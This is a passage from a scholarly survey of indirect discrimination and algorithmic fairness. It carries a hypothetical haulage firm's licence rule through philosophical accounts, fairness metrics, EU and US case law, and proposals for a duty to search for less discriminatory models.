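Some scholars reject the graphs altogether. One objection draws on the statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation". *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarises the argument that race and sex should not appear in a graph as causes because nobody can assign people a different race or sex in an experiment.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a deeper objection to modelling sex in a causal graph. An analyst who uses such a graph assumes that its arrows are separate mechanisms, so that changing one leaves the others as they were. This requires sex to be a bodily trait that exists on its own and causes social facts, such as which departments women apply to. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these facts are instead part of what sex is as a social status.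 In the haulage example, the belief that driving lorries is men's work would be part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society. If an analyst removes this belief from the graph and keeps everything else, the graph no longer describes the group that the law protects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would first model what makes up the social category and then debate which treatment of it is wrong.

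Defenders such as Pearl and the philosopher Clark Glymour reply that something can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid the problem by intervening on proxies, such as the name on a CV, which anyone can change. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reports a similar argument, that experimenters can vary the race a decision-maker perceives even if they cannot vary race itself.

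These last two replies work well for the direct path. If an employer rejects a CV with a woman's name and accepts the same CV with a man's, the name changed the decision, whatever sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would still dispute the usual interpretation of such experiments, but not that the employer responded to the name. The replies work much less well for the indirect path, because no experiment can show whether a particular woman would have got a lorry licence if she had grown up as a man.

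A court can decide a disparate impact claim without answering that question. A woman who challenges the haulage firm's preference has to show that the preference causes the gap in selection, not that her sex caused her to lack a licence. She can show this with the numbers of men and women who hold a licence, and the UK Supreme Court held in *Essop* that claimants need not explain why such numbers differ.

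## Since 2018: when a lawful difference is still unfair

Suppose the haulage firm wins its case. The court accepts that the licence helps to identify good drivers, the women cannot prove that more training would work as well, and the firm goes on selecting 34% of men and 26% of women. The women might still say that the firm treats them unfairly. Philosophers disagree about whether they would be right and about what would make the treatment unfair. This affects how good an employer's reasons must be, because a reason may be enough to rebut one complaint but not another.

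### What is wrong with a neutral rule?

One view is that such rules keep whole groups worse off. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, uses the term patterned inequality for a society whose worse-off people disproportionately share a socially important trait such as race or sex. If few women drive lorries, employers expect women to lack the skills, women see little point in getting a licence, and the expectation becomes true. Eidelson would object to this pattern even if it had arisen innocently and the firm had not wronged any particular woman. On this view, a woman gets a right to sue because hiring her would reduce the inequality.

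Eidelson argues that even perfect selection on merit would reproduce the pattern, and that imperfect prediction makes it worse. Able members of a disadvantaged group often look less promising on paper, because they have less in common with people who have already done well. The same is true at the haulage firm, where women are half of the 100 applicants who would drive well but only 17 of the 40 good drivers hired each year.

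An employer therefore cannot fully answer this complaint by proving that its criterion predicts best. Eidelson distinguishes two legal standards. The weaker one requires the employer to show that the practice is the best way to achieve its ordinary goals, and the stronger one also requires the benefit to be large enough to justify the harm to the group. American law is closer to the weaker standard, while the Court of Justice applied the stronger one in *CHEZ*. Eidelson's argument favours the stronger standard, but only if narrowing the gap helps the group. If a bank relaxed its lending criteria and many of the new Black borrowers lost their homes, the original criteria might have been better for the group.

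The philosopher Sophia Moreau focuses more on what happens to individuals. In *Indirect Discrimination*, a chapter of the 2020 book *Faces of Inequality*, she argues that a neutral rule can fail to treat people as equals in three ways. It can subordinate them by ignoring their needs, leave them without a basic good such as clean water, or deny them "deliberative freedom", roughly the freedom to make choices without constantly having to consider one's race or sex. A promotion test can do this if it assumes a background that few minority candidates have. Because direct discrimination can wrong people in the same three ways, Moreau sees no reason to make indirect discrimination easier to justify.

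Canada has applied a single test to direct and indirect discrimination since 1999, when its Supreme Court decided the case of Tawney Meiorin, a forest firefighter who lost her job because she took 49 seconds too long to run 2.5 kilometres. Her employer had to show that it could not accommodate her without undue hardship, which it could not do. American courts upheld SEPTA's running test, although it excluded women in much the same way.

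Deborah Hellman argues that indirect discrimination can be unfair because it compounds past injustice. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman 2017) revives an idea from a 1969 case about a seniority system that kept Black paper workers out of better-paid jobs. The court held that an employer whose system carries past discrimination into the present is still discriminating, except as far as safety and efficiency require. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman 2020) presents a more general principle. Someone compounds an injustice by taking it, or its immediate effects, as a reason to do something that makes the victim even worse off. This is a reason against the action, but not a decisive one. Hellman interprets business necessity as a way to rule out practices whose benefits do not outweigh the harm.

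Other writers doubt that these practices are discrimination. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Eidelson traced the intrinsic wrong of some discrimination to disrespect for the person, and suggested that some indirect cases, though suspect, may not be discrimination. The legal philosopher John Gardner argued that a height rule discriminates directly, but on the basis of height. Moreau replies that this description omits what makes the rule wrong, its effect on women. The label matters more for how much blame an employer deserves than for whether the employer should change the rule.

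Lippert-Rasmussen's *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* goes further and denies that indirect discrimination is unjust in itself. Suppose that language tests keep immigrants out of humanities degrees, so they study law and medicine instead and end up better off than everyone else. The tests put them at a disadvantage, but it is hard to see how they are treated unjustly. Group averages can also mislead. In another example, a new rule lowers men's average benefit from 110 to 100, but only because the best-off 5% of men fall from 490 to 100, while all other men rise from 90 to 100. On this view, an employer could defend a practice by pointing to a just overall distribution, which no court could easily assess.

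Lippert-Rasmussen also raises the levelling-down objection. The haulage firm could close its gap by hiring eight fewer men, which would not help any woman. Anyone who thinks the gap itself is unjust must say that this would be better in one respect. The other accounts can mostly avoid this, because they object to what the gap does to women or to how it arose.

### Equality of opportunity as a metric

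Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to identify the moral view behind each fairness metric. They usually start from three versions of equality of opportunity. The formal version requires employers to choose by relevant qualifications, however people acquired them. John Rawls's "fair" version requires people with the same native talent and willingness to use it to have the same prospects, whatever their social background. In the luck egalitarian version, people are responsible for their choices but not for circumstances they did not choose.

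Hoda Heidari, Michele Loi, Krishna Gummadi and Andreas Krause set out a common structure in *A Moral Framework for Understanding Fair ML through Economic Models of Equality of Opportunity* (2019). They separate what people are accountable for, *d*, from circumstances that should not matter, *c*. In their Rawlsian version, a decision rule is fair if the distribution *F* of benefits *u* is the same for people with the same *d*:

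*F*(*u* | *c*, *d*) = *F*(*u* | *c*′, *d*).

Joachim Baumann, Corinna Hertweck, Loi and Christoph Heitz developed a related approach in 2022. In this approach, a developer has to state which groups to compare, what a decision is worth to the people affected, and which attribute, if any, justifies unequal shares. The choice of attribute largely determines the metric. The haulage firm passes only one of the three metrics below.

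| Attribute that justifies unequal shares | Men selected | Women selected | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 26% | Demographic parity |
| The licence | 50% with one, 10% without | 50% with one, 10% without | Conditional demographic parity |
| Doing the job well | 46% of those who would | 34% of those who would | Equal opportunity |

The developer must also choose a pattern of distribution, which need not be equality. One alternative is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Hiring eight fewer men would not serve that aim, because the women's rate would stay at 26%. The levelling-down objection therefore doesn't apply to this rule.

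Heidari and colleagues treat equalised odds, which includes the equal opportunity metric, as a case of Rawlsian equality of opportunity. This match depends on holding people accountable for their true outcomes. Suppose that local schools taught only boys to drive. Men and women have the same talent and ambition, but 50 of 100 men and only 30 of 100 women would do the job well. The firm gives everyone a perfect road test and hires 60% of the good drivers of each sex, 30 men and 18 women, and nobody else. This satisfies equalised odds, because the metric compares men and women by their driving ability after the unequal schooling. But it fails Rawls's own standard, because women have an 18% chance of a job while equally talented and ambitious men have a 30% chance.

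The match also assumes that selection is worth the same to everyone who gets it. This is plausible for a driving job but less so for a loan, because a borrower who cannot repay may be worse off than an applicant the bank turned down.

Heidari and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer for their luck-egalitarian version. Roemer compares people at the same rank within their own group. Suppose the haulage firm could rank its original applicants, separately for each sex, by their progress towards a licence. The top 40 of each sex have one. The next 20 men also have one, but the next 20 women do not. Those men have a 50% chance of selection and the women at the same ranks have 10%, which accounts for the whole gap of eight people. Roemer's method assumes that any difference between the sexes in typical effort is itself a product of circumstances. That may be right for lorry licences, but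 the assumption needs to be justified. An American employer that used such ranks would also be repeating a US Employment Service practice that Congress stopped.

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) gives counterexamples to the rule that selection rates should be equal whenever an injustice caused the difference in qualifications. Knowing that a difference is unjust is not enough to determine who should correct it or whether equal selection rates would help.

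### Qualifications shaped by unequal schooling

Hellman imagines Aliyah, who went to a badly funded school in a poor neighbourhood and lacks the skills that employers want. An employer that rejects her for lacking those skills usually acts lawfully if the job really needs them. Duke Power lost because its tests had no proven connection with the work, not because Black workers had attended segregated schools.

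Aliyah's record is accurate, unlike the ratings of good workers whom prejudiced managers underrate. Correcting those ratings makes the data more accurate, so the employer gains too. Hellman expects cases like Aliyah's to matter more as data improve. She thinks the employer bears some responsibility because it chooses the criteria and their weights, knowing that schools are unequal. It therefore has a reason to give less weight to Aliyah's poor skills. Hellman accepts that this may help only candidates who are slightly less qualified than their competitors.

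Employers seldom know why a particular applicant lacks a skill, but Hellman replies that they can act on the best evidence available, and that their reason to act is stronger the more likely the injustice. It is harder to explain why injustice should matter more than bad luck. Suppose one woman has no lorry licence because an instructor refused to teach women, and another because she grew up far from any driving school. Hellman is confident only that the employer has a duty to the first, though she does not rule out a similar duty to the second. Eidelson's account would treat them alike, since hiring either would change the pattern equally. That makes his account easier for an employer to apply, but it gives less weight to the wrong the instructor did to the first woman.

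### Separate cut-offs, and who gains from them

Eidelson cites an argument by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that a decision-maker who cares about the make-up of those selected should keep the most accurate prediction and adjust the cut-off for each group. The UCLA Anderson Review uses a medical example to explain how leaving group membership out of a model can make its results less accurate and less fair. The law often forbids what Kleinberg and colleagues recommend, particularly in the United States.

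The moral case is weaker than it looks when the score misses something important. Under the haulage firm's plan to select 60% of licensed women and 43% of licensed men, good drivers of both sexes have a 40% chance of a job. But the 20 good women drivers whom the licence rule overlooks, because they have no licence, still have a 10% chance. The plan compensates for them by hiring more women who already have a licence. This matters little if the aim is to change who drives lorries. But if the aim is to stop wronging particular women, the plan helps the wrong ones, and a licensed man can fairly ask why he should lose out. A road test would serve both aims better.

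### People outside the protected groups

Forty of the male applicants have no licence either, and five of them would drive well. If they could not afford lessons, they may have as strong a moral complaint as the women, but in most places they cannot claim discrimination based on poverty. Lippert-Rasmussen asks why people with low incomes and obese people are missing from the usual lists of protected groups, although neutral rules seriously disadvantage both. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that EU law does not prohibit discrimination based on obesity as such, though an obese worker may count as disabled. Michigan law, by contrast, prohibits discrimination based on weight or height.

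The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists more protected grounds than the employment directives, including property, birth and social origin. But Regoli and colleagues note that it applies to EU institutions and member states and does not directly bind private companies. Eidelson accepts that some people who are just as badly off get no help, because helping them would not reduce patterned inequality. This may explain why the law protects some groups first, but it does not give the men who could not afford a licence a reason to think the result is fair.

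Algorithms add to the problem because they can sort people into classes that nobody had thought of and that do not correlate with any protected characteristic. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that this could still be unfair, for example if it reinforces social inequality. One employer that rejects users of a certain web browser does little harm, but if most employers bought the same model, those people could struggle to find work anywhere. It would be hard to explain what was wrong with this on either Eidelson's or Hellman's account, because the browser users are not a recognised social group and nobody had wronged them before.

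### An employer's savings

European courts do not let an employer justify indirect discrimination by cost alone, but most moral accounts treat cost as a reason that must be weighed. Hellman's example is a life insurer that charges victims of domestic abuse more because they are more likely to die. She thinks the insurer should charge them the normal rate and spread the cost among all its customers. An insurer that did this alone might lose business to competitors, so she suggests a law that binds all insurers, like those many American states have adopted.

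The same reasoning applies to training. If only one haulage firm dropped its preference for licence holders, it would have to train 20 more recruits a year and might lose contracts to cheaper rivals. If all firms had to drop it, none would lose out to the others. But the firm would also get only 30 good drivers out of 60, instead of 40, which could endanger other road users. A rule against relying on cost alone does not help a court weigh that risk, whereas the stronger standard Eidelson describes would require the court to consider it.

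Moreau argues that it can be fair to make an employer bear the cost of changing a practice without implying that the employer is to blame, even though many other people also contribute to a group's disadvantage. She does think, however, that many employers are to blame because they have been negligent.

### When a broader ban is easier to justify

After *Achbita* and *WABE*, a ban on all religious signs is easier to defend than a ban on headscarves alone, although a rule that harms more people usually needs a better reason. Van den Brink attributes this to an assumption that direct discrimination is a different and greater wrong than indirect discrimination. He argues that the law prohibits both to reduce the disadvantages of vulnerable groups, so an aim that cannot justify direct discrimination should not easily justify indirect discrimination. He quotes the warning in *Meiorin* that neutral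 wording can give a discriminatory employer an "undeserved cloak of legitimacy".

The levelling-down objection applies here too. A general ban treats the headscarf, the turban and the kippah alike, but a Muslim employee gains nothing when a Sikh colleague also has to choose between his religion and his job. The best defence of the Court is that a ban aimed at one religion also insults its followers. Hellman thinks explicit classifications by race and sex are more likely to demean people, so she accepts that the law may treat direct discrimination more strictly. This could explain why an employer needs an especially good reason to single out headscarves, but not why customers' discomfort should justify banning every religious sign.

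### What people think is fair

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues asked 576 Americans about ten inputs to COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Of the 196 respondents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges in bail decisions. But 71% thought it unfair to use a defendant's education and behaviour at school, and 67% objected to using the criminal history of family and friends.

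Respondents also rated each input on eight properties, such as whether it was relevant, reliable, private or a matter of choice. A simple statistical model using only these ratings correctly predicted about 88% of their fairness judgments. Relevance mattered most, with each extra point on a seven-point scale multiplying the odds of a "fair" judgment by 2.47. The two properties closest to indirect discrimination, whether an input harms protected groups and whether group membership causes it, did not significantly improve the predictions. Respondents also disagreed most about these two, which suggests they would struggle to agree on a causal graph.

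*The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach, 2021) extended the survey to 2,157 respondents and six kinds of decision: bail, child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. The eight properties together predicted 82.0% of judgments, and relevance alone often did as well or better. Because some people might use "relevant" to mean "fair", Albach ran a further survey that replaced relevance with a statement that the input would make decisions more accurate. In most cases, this accuracy property still predicted judgments better than all the others combined.

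This is close to the view that accurate prediction justifies a disparity. But Albach's sample was 59% male and 68% white, and some results changed when the majority groups were excluded. Among non-white respondents to the accuracy version, whether an input caused the outcome best predicted their judgments about hospital decisions. Among women, added accuracy predicted judgments about insurance much less well than in the full sample. Respondents also judged one input at a time, without seeing how many people from each group it would exclude. None of the six decisions was about hiring.

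When people judge whether an algorithm is fair, their own outcome can matter more than its effect on groups. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that respondents rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this had a larger effect on their ratings than being told it was very biased against particular groups. If the haulage firm surveyed only its recruits about the licence rule, it would probably get a favourable answer.

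## Since 2020: European lawyers test the fairness metrics

A European judge hearing a claim against the haulage firm would have to decide whether its preference for licence holders puts women at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether the firm can justify it. Most research on fairness metrics had started from American law, but from 2020 several groups of lawyers and computer scientists examined whether the metrics could help a European court answer either question.

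### Contextual equality

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) studied judgments of the Court of Justice and national courts to find out how judges measure a disadvantage. They found that judges have no fixed method and decide in each case whom a rule affects, which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and what evidence to accept. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality". They think it serves the law well, but it leaves developers without a standard to build into software.

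For example, the relevant statistics depend on where a rule applies. The Court rejected figures showing that most part-time workers in Berlin were women, because the disputed rule applied throughout Germany. In *Gerster* (1997), the Court accepted figures for Bavaria as sufficient because the rule covered only Bavarian civil servants. Sometimes the Court needs no figures. In *Schnorbus* (2000), it considered a preference for applicants who had done military service to be obviously disadvantageous to women, since only men in Germany had to serve.

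In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court described a "best approach" to statistics, which Wachter and colleagues call its gold standard. Under this approach, a court compares the proportions of men who can and cannot satisfy a rule with the same proportions for women. But the Court often does not follow it. In *Gerster*, it relied on women making up 87% of the part-timers and did not look at the full-timers, although it had the figures for them.

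Wachter and colleagues identify two tests behind the judgments that use statistics. Let *A* be a protected group's share of the people who benefit from a rule, and *D* its share of the people who lose out.

- **Demographic disparity** exists if *D* > *A*.
- **Negative dominance** exists if *D* > 50% > *A*, so the group must make up most of the losers and a minority of the winners.

Women are 26 of the 60 people the haulage firm selects (43%) and 74 of the 140 it rejects (53%), so the firm's decisions show both. The two tests always agree when the group makes up half of the people affected, so judges in the early sex discrimination cases had little reason to choose between them.

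The negative dominance test gives small minorities very little protection. A company with 100 white and 10 Black employees that denies a bonus to all the Black employees could pass by also denying it to ten white employees. A ban on beards would pass too, because so many British men have beards that Sikhs make up only about 2% of those it excludes. Wachter and colleagues reasonably recommend that courts use demographic disparity instead.

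### Conditional demographic disparity

Their main proposal is conditional demographic disparity (CDD), which makes the same comparison among people who share some attribute *R*, such as a licence. There is a disparity if

*D*ᴿ > *A*ᴿ,

where *D*ᴿ is the group's share of the rejected people with that attribute and *A*ᴿ its share of the selected ones. The idea comes from conditional demographic parity, but Wachter and colleagues want courts to see the size of the gap instead of a pass or a fail. To summarise several groups in one pair of numbers, they average the shares, weighting each group by its number of applicants.

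| Haulage firm's applicants | Women's share of those selected | Women's share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43% | 53% |
| With a licence | 40% | 40% |
| Without a licence | 60% | 60% |
| Average of the two licence groups | 50% | 50% |

The disparity disappears once the comparison accounts for the licence. Wachter and colleagues find a similar pattern in the Berkeley admissions data. In the six departments they examine, women were 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. After conditioning on department, the figures are 42% and 40%, a slight advantage for women.

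However, nearly all of that advantage comes from one department, which admitted 82% of its 108 female applicants and 62% of its 825 male ones. Wachter and colleagues attribute the variation between departments to chance, but this gap is about four standard errors, far too large to be chance. An average can also hide discrimination completely. In the earlier example, the haulage firm favours men among licence holders and women among everyone else. Women would average 65% of those selected and 52% of those rejected, which would suggest that the firm simply favours women. A court should therefore look at the separate groups as well. Wachter and colleagues allow this where there is already a reason to suspect that a particular group is treated unfairly, but they warn that anyone who searches every possible group will find some that look biased by chance.

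CDD provides evidence for the first step of a case, which is to establish whether there is a disadvantage that the employer must explain. Wachter and colleagues stress that it cannot show whether a disparity is justified, which only a court can decide. For example, the table would look the same if the firm were hiring for its accounts office, where the licence is useless.

The choice of *R* can still bring justification in too early. A court that looked only at the two 40% figures would find no disadvantage, and the firm would never have to explain why it wants a licence. The "qualified" labour pool in *Wards Cove* creates the same problem. A court would be safer using the figures for all applicants to decide whether the firm needs a justification. If the firm then justifies the licence, the conditional figures can show whether anything else adds to the gap. Conditioning on a different attribute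 may also change the answer. Among applicants who would do the job well, women are on average 42.5% of those selected and 55% of those rejected.

### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics

When England cancelled school exams in 2020, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise pupils' grades. It adjusted each school's results to match its past performance, so an excellent pupil at a school with poor past results could receive a lower grade than she deserved. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) argues that the algorithm worked as designed, and that many fairness metrics have a similar fault because they treat the past as a neutral starting point.

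They call a metric "bias preserving" if a model that predicts its labels perfectly will always satisfy it, and "bias transforming" if such a model might not. They classify 13 of 20 metrics from a 2018 review as bias preserving, including equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration. Two of the 13 qualify only if a model can predict perfectly without using the protected characteristic directly. The seven bias-transforming metrics are demographic parity, conditional demographic parity, four causal metrics, and "fairness through awareness", which requires similar treatment for people who are similar by some chosen measure.

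Their legal argument starts from the view that EU law pursues substantive equality, which takes account of groups' unequal starting points, and not just formal equality, which treats like cases alike. If an industry has long disadvantaged women, an accurate model that satisfies a bias-preserving metric will probably disadvantage them too. A claimant could therefore use the industry's history as evidence of disadvantage. The employer would then have to prove that its approach was necessary, and Wachter and colleagues expect most employers to fail because a bias-transforming metric would do less harm. The researchers still accept bias-preserving metrics for diagnosing problems and for decisions where the existing pattern is acceptable.

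Whether a metric is bias preserving or bias transforming does not determine whether it helps a disadvantaged group. The haulage firm satisfies conditional demographic parity, a bias transforming metric, if the chosen attribute is the licence. It fails equal opportunity, a bias preserving metric, because it overlooks a larger share of good female drivers than of good male ones. In this case the supposedly conservative metric detects unfairness that the supposedly progressive one misses. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that developers could choose whichever attribute suits them, and recommend publishing the choice so that others can challenge it.

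The word "bias" is also apt only if something is wrong with the labels. If the labels came from a reliable road test, a perfect model would pick out 50 men and 50 women, and there would be no bias to preserve. The number 13 is weak evidence about practice, because it counts definitions, not how many people use them. Classification researchers most often use demographic parity, which is one of the other seven.

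The argument about necessity is weaker still, because an alternative counts only if it also achieves the employer's aim. The haulage firm could achieve demographic parity by dropping its preference for licence holders, but it would then hire fewer good drivers. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that equalising loan approvals could bankrupt borrowers who cannot repay. Substantive equality also probably does not require so much of employers, because the Court in *Bilka* refused to make them compensate for workers' family responsibilities.

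Their practical objection to bias-preserving metrics is harder to answer. An employer cannot check whether a model in use satisfies equal opportunity without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, and to find out, the employer might have to hire some of them at random.

### Why the law is not a decision tree

Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, explain why developers can't reduce the law to a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in "lawful" or "unlawful". The principle that equals deserve equal treatment is empty until someone decides what makes people equal. A developer who uses demographic parity assumes that recorded outcomes should not affect who gets a benefit, while one who uses equalised odds accepts those outcomes as a reason for a gap between groups. Judges make similar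 assumptions, often without stating them, and these vary from case to case.

One of their examples is *YS v NK* (2020), in which an Austrian austerity measure cut certain large pensions, most of which belonged to men. The Advocate General wrote that this reflected men's existing advantages in pay and management jobs. She thought a less demanding justification would do because the cut did not worsen inequality between the sexes. A formula such as demographic parity would miss this distinction because it gives the same result whichever sex is ahead.

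*Cresco* (2019) concerned a public holiday that Austrian law gave only to members of certain churches. The Court held that the employer could not restore equality by taking the holiday away, and had to offer it to everyone until the law changed. The haulage firm could satisfy demographic parity by hiring eight fewer men, but that would be the kind of levelling down the Court rejected.

Weerts and colleagues want developers to stop looking for the right value of a metric and instead explain why a particular distribution is right in its context and who should bear the burden of inequality. This is good advice, but it leaves developers in a difficult position, because they have to choose a design before any judge has seen it. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) suggest that legislation could set a margin for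 acceptable disparities. If a developer stayed within the margin, a claimant would have to prove discrimination; otherwise, the law would presume it. This would be a stronger version of the four-fifths rule. The margin seems more useful for deciding when to investigate than for protecting developers, because a model can stay within it overall and still treat licensed women worse.

The same paper tests how enforcing demographic parity affects CDD. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues trained models on three public datasets and conditioned on one attribute in each: prior convictions for the COMPAS data on reoffending, education for the census income data, and grades for law school admissions. In the table, 1 means no disparity. "Before" is a model without a fairness constraint, and "after" is the version they judged best balanced fairness and accuracy.

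| Data and protected characteristic | Demographic parity before | After | CDD before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Census income, sex | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Law school, race | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

On the COMPAS data, the overall gap between Black and white defendants shrank, but the gap among those with similar numbers of prior convictions grew, so enforcing one metric can make the other worse.

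The experiments are small, and none is about hiring. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues chose the three attributes arbitrarily because they had no experts to consult, yet they call the disparity that remains after conditioning "unethical". They also treat the difference between the two measures as the part of the gap that the attribute explains. This is a mistake because demographic parity here compares selection rates, while CDD compares shares. For the haulage firm, the ratio of selection rates is 0.76 and the ratio of women's shares is 0.82, even before conditioning on the licence.

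### Can an employer justify a hiring model?

If an employer's model puts women at a disadvantage, the employer has to prove that the model serves a legitimate aim and is suitable and necessary. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2022), in *Discriminatory AI and the Law*, argues that this duty implies standards for how companies make predictions about people. Other scholars had called for a new "right to reasonable inferences", but she thinks discrimination law already contains one, although lawyers and computer scientists still have to work out the details.

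Finding good drivers is clearly a legitimate aim. Employers cannot justify discrimination by cost alone, so cheaper recruitment is not enough. The aim also has to match what the model predicts. If the haulage firm says it wants safe drivers but its model selects people who resemble past recruits, the firm has to explain why it needs such people.

A model that predicts no better than chance is not suitable for any hiring aim. If nobody knows how accurate the model is, the employer should also lose, because it bears the burden of proof. An employer with some evidence will probably offer the model's accuracy on a test set, meaning past records that the developer kept out of training. Weerts and colleagues accept that a court might find this sufficient, but point out that the records may contain biased ratings, new applicants may differ from past ones, and conditions change.

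The licence example shows how misleading such a figure can be. If the firm predicts that only licence holders will do the job well, it is right about 150 of the 200 applicants, or 75%. But it is right about 80% of the men and only 70% of the women. If prejudiced supervisors rated every driver without a licence as poor, the recorded accuracy would rise to 87.5%. As von Ungern-Sternberg notes, applicants who are not hired cannot show that they would have been good employees, so they could hardly prove the prediction wrong.

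EU law does not set a minimum accuracy, and no single percentage would suit every job. In the census experiment, the constraint reduced accuracy from 80% to between 60% and 70%, below the 76% that a model would achieve by predicting a low income for everyone. Such a model would be useless for hiring because it would never select anybody. It is better to compare the performance of the people selected with that of the people the employer would otherwise have hired. At the haulage firm, 40 of the 60 recruits do well, compared with 30 if it chose at random. Mukundan and colleagues would count this benefit only as far as the firm had evidence for it.

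In December 2020 an Italian court, the Bologna tribunal, found that Deliveroo's algorithm for scoring its food delivery riders was indirectly discriminatory. Riders with better reliability scores got an earlier choice of shifts, and those who missed a shift or cancelled late had their scores lowered, even if they had been on strike. Deliveroo had not shown how the algorithm worked, so it could not prove that the scores were justified.

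Even an accurate model may be unnecessary. The haulage firm would have to rule out less harmful ways of finding good drivers, and a road test would find more of them and close the gap. If the test is affordable, the preference for licence holders should fail. If it isn't, and more training is also unrealistic, a court that follows *CHEZ* might weigh the benefits of the preference against its harm. Compared with random selection, the firm gets ten more good drivers a year and women get four fewer jobs. That could be proportionate for heavy lorries, because a bad driver may kill someone.

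### Real differences and accurate predictions

The legal scholar Philipp Hacker argued in 2018 that whether an employer can justify using a model that disadvantages a group depends largely on why it does so. If biased data distort the predictions, the employer can hardly claim that the model is a good way to find capable workers. But if the model is accurate and the groups really differ in the quality it predicts, the employer can usually justify using it. Weerts and colleagues cite a claim even more favorable to employers, that indirect discrimination by machine learning will pass the Court's proportionality test "in most scenarios".

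Other scholars are stricter. Wachter and colleagues would not treat a real difference between groups as neutral if past inequality caused it. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that some biased models discriminate directly, in which case accuracy is no defence. Weerts and colleagues also infer from *YS v NK* that if a disparity needs less justification when it leaves existing inequality unchanged, it should need more when it reinforces that inequality.

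Hacker's distinction helps to decide whether a model is suitable, but it does not establish that the model is necessary. The term "real difference" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a difference in how well the groups would do the job or a difference in something that merely predicts this. Fewer of the haulage firm's female applicants hold a licence, and the licence does predict good driving, so the firm could truthfully say that its model is accurate and reflects a real difference. Yet equal numbers of the men and women would do the job well. An employer that relies on a real difference should have to show that the groups differ in how well they would do the job.

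A claimant who disputes an employer's use of an algorithm needs information that the employer or its software supplier holds. *Implications of the AI Act for Non-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) notes that people who suspect discrimination may be unable to prove it without access to the model or its training data. In February 2025 the Court of Justice gave them some help under data protection law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian woman had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company that ran the check had used her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If the company claimed the details were trade secrets, it had to give them to a court or data protection authority, which would decide what she could see. A rejected job applicant could use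 the same right where an automated system made the decision. But an explanation of her own score would not tell her how many other women the employer had rejected, which she would need to know to prove indirect discrimination with statistics.

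## Since 2022: the search for less discriminatory algorithms

The haulage firm could lose in either legal system if someone finds a fairer way to identify good drivers. The women who sue would struggle to find one because the firm holds the records. Since 2022, American researchers have argued that organisations that use algorithms should have to search for fairer ones themselves, and have worked out how such a search could proceed.

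### Model multiplicity

For most prediction tasks, many models are about equally accurate but make different predictions about individuals, and their selection rates for the same group can differ. In 2022 the computer scientists Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas used the term model multiplicity for this finding. It undermines employers' common argument that any fairer model would be less accurate, because that argument assumes there is a single best model.

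This is possible because two models can make the same number of mistakes but make them about different people. The table compares the licence, as a predictor of who will drive well, with an imaginary second model.

| | Good men missed | Good women missed | Unsuitable men passed | Unsuitable women passed | All men passed | All women passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 5 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
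| Second model | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 51 | 49 |

Both models classify 150 of the 200 applicants correctly. Both reject 25 good drivers and accept 25 unsuitable ones, so the firm has no business reason to prefer the licence.

Finding a model that produces the results in the second row is harder than writing them down. If the firm has recorded only who holds a licence, no formula can distinguish the 20 good women without one from the other 40. The firm would need more information, such as their experience with vans.

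Developers are also unlikely to find a fairer model by chance. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* finds that models picked at random from those with about equal accuracy are much less fair than the fairest of them. A developer who accepts a slightly larger loss of accuracy has far more models to choose from, but should expect the chosen model to lose nearly as much accuracy as the developer allows.

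### A duty to search

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues from multiplicity that an employer can hardly call its model necessary if, with reasonable effort, it could have found another that predicts equally well with a smaller disparity. The paper therefore proposes making a reasonable search part of the employer's proof of business necessity. Even if the employer proved necessity, a claimant could still win by producing an alternative the employer had missed.

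Some old cases support their view. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), a federal appeals court required employers to show that no acceptable alternative would serve their purpose as well with less effect on a racial group. Several other appeals courts followed it. As late as 2006, in a case about a strength test at a Dial meat plant, another appeals court treated the lack of alternatives as part of what the employer had to prove.

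The obvious objection is that Title VII now requires the claimant to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Black and colleagues ask for somewhat less than proof that no alternative exists, but a court could still answer that Congress gave this task to claimants, not employers. Their argument seems stronger as a proposal to regulators than as a reading of the statute.

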